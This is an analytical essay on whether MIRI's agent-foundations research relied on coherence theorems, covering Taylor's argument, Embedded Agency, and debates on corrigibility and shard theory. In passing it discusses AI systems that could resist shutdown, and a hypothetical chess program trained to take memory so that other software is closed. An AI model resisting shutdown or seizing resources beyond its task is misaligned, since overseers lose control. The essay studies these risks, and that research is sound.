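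Early AI-risk researchers concluded that a system can pass its tests and still behave unexpectedly in use. Developers therefore need to know exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why that system should solve it. Theorists could start defining the problem, but they couldn't study why a particular system should solve it until there were designs to examine.

This reason doesn't depend on coherence. The genetic algorithm had no preferences that anyone could have exploited with a series of trades. It searched through many designs, and some that scored well were ones its users hadn't imagined.

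### Taylor's five steps

Jessica Taylor wrote a more detailed version of MIRI's reasoning in 2017, after conversations with Soares and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. She distinguished an AI system's top-level reasoning, which the designers understand because they wrote the method, from its subsystem reasoning, which the method produces and the designers don't understand.

In AlphaGo, the top level includes the search through possible moves and the program's practice games against itself. The subsystem reasoning is whatever happens inside the neural network that suggests moves. A genetic algorithm that breeds video-game players is a starker example, because the designers understand the breeding but may have no idea how the winning players choose their moves.

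Taylor's argument also uses two terms from MIRI's discussions. Good consequentialist reasoning means working out well what different actions would lead to and choosing between them on that basis. A pivotal act is one large enough to change humanity's prospects decisively, such as preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will use good consequentialist reasoning.
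2. If AI development continues along its default path, this reasoning will not be at the top level.
3. It will therefore be in subsystems that the designers don't understand.
4. Reasoning of this kind will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
5. The default path therefore leads to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and to catastrophe.

None of these steps uses a coherence theorem. An agent that gives the Allais answers can still predict the effects of its actions very well, so the claim about good reasoning doesn't require consistent preferences.

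The coherence argument could most plausibly support the claim that hidden reasoning comes with a goal. But Shah's twitching robot shows that the theorems don't imply that a system has goals, so the claim needs evidence about what search and training tend to produce. Humans are the usual example, since natural selection favoured whatever spread genes but produced animals that want many other things.

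Taylor saw four ways to respond. People could use AI only as a tool and do the planning themselves, though this might be much less effective. They could hope that ordinary methods would stay understandable, as AlphaGo's mostly had. They could learn to align a system whose best reasoning was hidden from them, which was Christiano's programme. Or they could find a simple core of good reasoning and persuade developers to build AI around it, which was the aim of MIRI's work on agent design.

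Taylor saw some merit in relying on ordinary methods. AlphaGo's search was already handling part of the problem of logical uncertainty without a formal theory, and this had caused no trouble yet. MIRI's researchers had a strong intuition that this luck would not last. Taylor admitted she was somewhat confused about the details.

Taylor also acknowledged the case's main weakness, which was that someone who accepted all five steps could still study good reasoning in other ways, such as by thinking about how to train agents that build models of the world. She thought MIRI's focus on problems like decision theory came mostly from intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. Intuitions about coherence may have been among them, but she didn't mention coherence.

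### Soares's correction

Taylor's post refers readers to Soares's comments, and one that is almost certainly his corrects her on the simple core. She had written as if MIRI thought the core would be important for making AI capable. Soares thought that good consequentialist reasoning has a short description, and that knowing it would help people build systems that do this reasoning in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He added that he would be noticeably less worried if people had to understand such reasoning before they could build highly capable AI, presumably because anyone able to build the system would then know how it worked.

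Taylor asked him whether he at least believed that the simple core must appear somewhere inside any highly capable system. He found this plausible for the designs humans are likely to reach, but wasn't very confident of it and was "not resting [his] argument on it".

This exchange is some of the best evidence about how much MIRI relied on the coherence argument. The claim Taylor put to the head of MIRI is close to what that argument would show if it worked, which is that every sufficiently capable system shares a structure. He thought the research was worth doing even if no such structure existed. He expected that people could build very capable systems in other ways, and that those systems would be much harder to align.

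Another reader agreed that subsystems would become cleverer than the methods that produced them, but expected these subsystems to be a "pile of hacks" with no simple description. That would be a problem for MIRI's theory even if the hacks produced perfectly coherent behaviour, because coherence describes the pattern of a system's choices, and many different mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

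### A case built on unknown errors

Dewey, writing from outside MIRI, reconstructed the argument in a similar way. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* starts from the premises that advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world and that people will at some point lose the ability to intervene in many plausible systems. On this argument, designers without a satisfactory account of how a system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should develop that account first.

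He stresses that this case for the research rests on guarding against errors nobody has thought of yet, not on preventing specific failures, and he compares the research to basic science. Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing all made important discoveries by working on what they couldn't explain, and few people could have predicted how useful the results would be. Open Philanthropy also tried to write more detailed cases for the research, but Dewey thought they did not capture MIRI's views well.

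Soares, who ran MIRI and was replying on its behalf, called the critic's steps about mistakes a decent summary of why MIRI gave this research priority, though he would have reworded the claim that even minor mistakes are catastrophic. He had therefore largely accepted a version of the argument that did not use coherence theorems.

But the comparison with basic science doesn't explain why MIRI's researchers looked for fundamental understanding in decision theory and logic. It would support any attempt to understand AI at a fundamental level, including a theory of why neural networks learn what they do. Dewey thought that MIRI would allow for other kinds of basic science but didn't know of any that looked as valuable.

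### Four reasons to study agent design

By 2022 people had defended the research in so many ways that Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the defences into four:

- The research is useful for AI safety in some way, whether or not it is the best thing to work on. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures.
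- People are too confused about minds and agency to have much hope of aligning AI, and the research makes them less confused. MIRI calls this deconfusion.
- The research will produce a theory precise enough for people to build at least one advanced AI that they understand from the ground up.
- The research will produce a theory precise enough to predict roughly how any advanced agent will behave, however people built it.

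One of the two kinds of precise theory has to work for at least one AI system, and the other has to work for all of them. The coherence argument would be most useful for the second kind, because it is supposed to apply to agents regardless of their design. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended the research on that basis. Critics attributed the view to MIRI, and John Wentworth, an independent researcher, held it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to the laws of quantum mechanics but lets people predict things they could never calculate directly from those laws.

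That finding is in tension with the Stanford talk, in which Yudkowsky claimed that sufficiently advanced agents in general will behave as if they had utility functions. He may have believed in a universal pattern without expecting MIRI's research to produce detailed predictions from it. His 2016 explanation of the research, which Rice and Manheim quote, was instead that he expected any technique people could use in a real AI to have a very simple core, and thought theorists could help most by stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were open.

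Most of the MIRI statements that Rice and Manheim collected are about confusion. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, wrote that he doesn't think "there's a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and he thought AI safety work was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about intelligence and agency. This suggests he did not believe that mathematics had already determined how every advanced agent must behave.

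Shah doubted that deconfusion would be enough. Theorists might produce a rough account of rationality, which other researchers would use to work out how learning systems should behave, and engineers would then use those conclusions to design a system. Each stage can add errors, so a rough account may be useless by the end. A precise theory could remain useful through all three stages, but Shah didn't expect MIRI to find one. His objection applies to most of MIRI's reasons for the research, and it would apply just as much if the coherence argument were sound.

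### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the most complete account of how MIRI's researchers chose their problems. It describes two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold every possible version of it in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and her own decision is one of the facts about it.

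Real AI systems are like Emmy, an agent that is part of the world it acts on, while existing theories of rational choice describe Alexei, who acts on his world from outside. Demski and Garrabrant present their problems as parts of a single mystery, how an agent like Emmy works, and call them largely a reorganization of the 2014 agenda. They say the two lists overlap because both efforts started from the question of which aspects of real-world optimization were the most confusing.

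MIRI's researchers worked on decision theory and logic because the existing account of an agent visibly broke down there. Demski and Garrabrant were worried that developers would still be using the wrong basic concepts when they built powerful systems. They deny that they were imagining a future AI that fails because it is "bad at counterfactuals", or one written in formal logic. They compare their own work to science and most other alignment research to engineering.

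Their account came five years after the agenda, when people had spent some time criticizing it, and researchers sometimes misremember why they started something. But it agrees with Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 description of theories that stopped working when the agent became part of its world.

Demski and Garrabrant also give a reason not to rely on testing. Suppose people want a program that only ever prints 1, and they can't read its code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To rule this out for a random program, people would have to watch it for longer than the slowest such program of the same length takes to print 0. As programs get longer, this time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Developers don't choose programs at random, so real systems may be much easier to trust. Even so, a long record of good behaviour can't provide certainty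 by itself, whether or not the program has coherent preferences.

### What would survive without the argument

Suppose that the coherence argument fails completely, so that advanced AI systems need not look like maximizers. Some of MIRI's problems would hardly change, and others would need a new formulation:

| Problem | Dependence on the argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, posed as finding a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button | High | Designers could use agents that have no utility function |
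| Value specification | Partial | Systems could still learn the wrong thing from examples, but what they learn need not be a utility function |
| Decision theory | Partial | Agents would still need to know what would happen if they acted differently, but there might be no single best action |
| Stable goals | Partial | Agents would still need grounds for trusting smarter successors, but might not protect a fixed goal |
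| Logical uncertainty | Low | Any reasoner with limited computing power has to estimate things it can't work out |
| World-models that contain the agent | Low | Every real system is part of the world it models |

Corrigibility depends most on the coherence argument. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether anyone could specify a utility function that would lead an agent maximizing it to switch its preferences on demand without trying to cause or prevent the switch. The suspend button shows that this is hard. An agent with Thornley's preferential gaps might have no preference between shutting down and finishing its task, and so no reason to try to influence the button. Designers have to solve the problem in its original form only if every capable agent will become a maximizer.

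Without the coherence argument, researchers would still want to be able to switch off a powerful system, and much of the danger would remain. An agent that wants to complete a task has a reason to avoid being shut down even if its other preferences are inconsistent.

Value specification depended less on the coherence argument, even though it is about giving an AI the right goal. In MIRI's example, a system fills the world with smiling dolls because it learned the wrong pattern from examples, which can happen to any trained system. One proposed method, inverse reinforcement learning, does assume coherence, though in people rather than machines. It usually treats a person's behaviour as an attempt to maximize some reward, and people who give the Allais answers don't fit that description well. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly define value learning as learning an agent's goals despite its inconsistencies.

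For decision theory, they use an example in which the agent's preferences are as simple as possible. It can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It also knows its own program, so it may be able to work out in advance which note it will take. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. The usual way to evaluate the other choice is to look at the cases where the agent takes the $10 and average what it gets in them. Those cases have a total probability of zero, so the calculation is

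P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

An agent that reasons by logical proof can take a $5 note when it could have taken a $10 note. Suppose it searches for a proof that one note leads to more money, and takes the $10 if it finds no proof in favour of the $5. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. The agent can prove that a proof of this statement would make it take the $5, and so would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

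The five-and-ten problem requires only a preference for $10 over $5, so an agent with gaps in its other preferences would face it too. Decision theory still counts as partly dependent on the coherence argument because Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that always identifies the best available action. An agent that can't rank some of its options may have several acceptable ones but no best one.

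Work on stable goals also depended only partly on the coherence argument. Any system that designs a smarter successor needs some reason to trust it, and the logical obstacles to that trust don't involve utilities. But whether an agent can be expected to defend its current goals depends on what kind of preferences it has. An agent with a fixed utility function has a clear reason to refuse any change to it, while an agent with looser and more changeable values may not.

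The low ratings for logical uncertainty and world-models need only one qualification. Garrabrant's logical induction uses a test that resembles a money pump. It requires that no trader with limited computing power be able to make unlimited profits from the reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. But this test is a standard for beliefs and doesn't predict what an AI will want.

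Outsiders' doubts about MIRI's research probably didn't come mainly from doubts about the coherence argument. By these ratings, corrigibility depends most on that argument, yet it attracted academic researchers. So did value specification, and Dewey notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made value alignment a central theme of his work. Agent design attracted much less interest, although it includes the two problems that hardly depend on the argument.

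### Did the focus on coherent agents set the field back?

In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the LessWrong user DragonGod (2023) argues that the agenda did depend on the coherence argument, "a bit". DragonGod defines a strongly coherent system as one whose decisions approximately maximize the expected value of a single, fixed utility function over states of the world, and argues that no human or animal is like this and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce such a system either. If so, DragonGod concludes, safety research for strongly coherent agents, such as decision theory, will mostly be useless for the systems people actually build.

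DragonGod prefers shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed. On this view, training gives a system many separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations and strengthened when it leads to reward. Mammals seem to fit this description. Fear, play and friendship helped their ancestors to survive and breed, but mammals care about these things for their own sake rather than as ways to have more descendants. DragonGod accepts that agents will avoid some wasteful behaviour, but expects them to keep their varied values as they do so.

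The post describes itself as low-confidence speculation. Decision theory is also a poor example, because the agent with the two banknotes doesn't need a fixed utility function, and corrigibility would have been a better one. If researchers spent years looking for a utility function that makes an agent accept shutdown, when an agent without a utility function would have sufficed, some of that effort was misdirected.

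One of several readers who replied accepted most of shard theory but thought that agents would still remove the conflicts they noticed among the things they cared about most. This reader thought they would not become maximizers in every respect, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their present values oppose. DragonGod made the same point to another reader by asking whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximizer of one simple utility function. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill because he wants to protect his goals, and most people would probably refuse DragonGod's pill for much the same reason.

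Another reader replied that agents with changeable values could build a maximizer without changing themselves, just as people are now building new kinds of AI without becoming them. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer on purpose, because developers can obtain sophisticated systems only by searching for them. The reader thought that a developer could wrap an existing AI in a program that repeatedly prompts it for plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. This might be inefficient and very unwise, but it seems possible, and a theory of maximizers would then be relevant whatever training produces by default.

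Other critics thought the whole discussion was too abstract. A commenter on Shah's essay described how a chess program might learn to shut down other software without having any information that other software exists. The program looks ahead through many possible moves, which uses a lot of memory. When the computer runs out, the operating system closes some programs to free more, and it may leave the chess program running. The chess program can then look further ahead and win more often, so training would reinforce the style of play that used up the memory.

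Another commenter replied that theorems about maximizers would never have led a programmer to think of this. Someone who understood memory management could prevent it with a simple limit. The commenter suggested that safety researchers might do more good by writing a checklist for whoever builds the first very capable AI. That advice is sensible for faults in ordinary code but less helpful for the reasoning that worried Taylor, because people learn little about what a trained neural network is doing by reading its source code.

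Kosoy defended studying strongly goal-directed agents even if the systems people eventually want are different. One of her proposals is an AI that learns what its user wants through conversation. It has no fixed preferences, and its beliefs need not stay consistent over time, but it still makes long-term plans about the physical world. She thought that trying to understand such agents before strongly goal-directed ones would be like trying to understand molecules without understanding atoms.

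The comparison works only if the simple agents are in some sense parts of the complicated ones. Some models have this structure, such as the committee whose two members each maximize a utility function, but nobody has shown that a trained network does. Simple cases can also be useful when they aren't components, as when physicists study motion without friction before they add it. Their value then depends on whether someone later adds what was left out. Demski and Garrabrant were trying to do this for ideal agents. They gave up the unrealistic assumptions that an agent is separate from its world and knows every consequence of its beliefs, but their research gave much less attention to incomplete preferences.

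### The argument as an explanation for other people

The coherence argument seems to have influenced how MIRI's researchers wrote down their problems more than which problems they chose. Its effect on people outside MIRI is easier to document. Yudkowsky put it at the start of his Stanford talk, before any of the research problems. In 2021, Grace still introduced it as a reason people gave for expecting advanced AI to be goal-directed.

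Shah reviewed his critique a year later and noted some disagreement about whether Yudkowsky had claimed that the theorems imply goal-directed agents. He didn't think it mattered much, because readers came away with that impression. He added that the critique would have been extremely useful to him a little over two years before the review, and that he had heard others found it useful too.

Newcomers who hear that a future AI might resist shutdown naturally ask why a machine should want anything. The coherence argument appealed to them because money pumps seem to answer that question and can be explained in a few minutes to someone who knows nothing about AI. "We are confused about what an agent is" doesn't answer it, even if it better describes why MIRI's researchers chose their problems. Some people who joined the field after 2016 may therefore have studied ideal agents because of the coherence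 theorems, although Soares and Fallenstein had given other reasons when they wrote the agenda.
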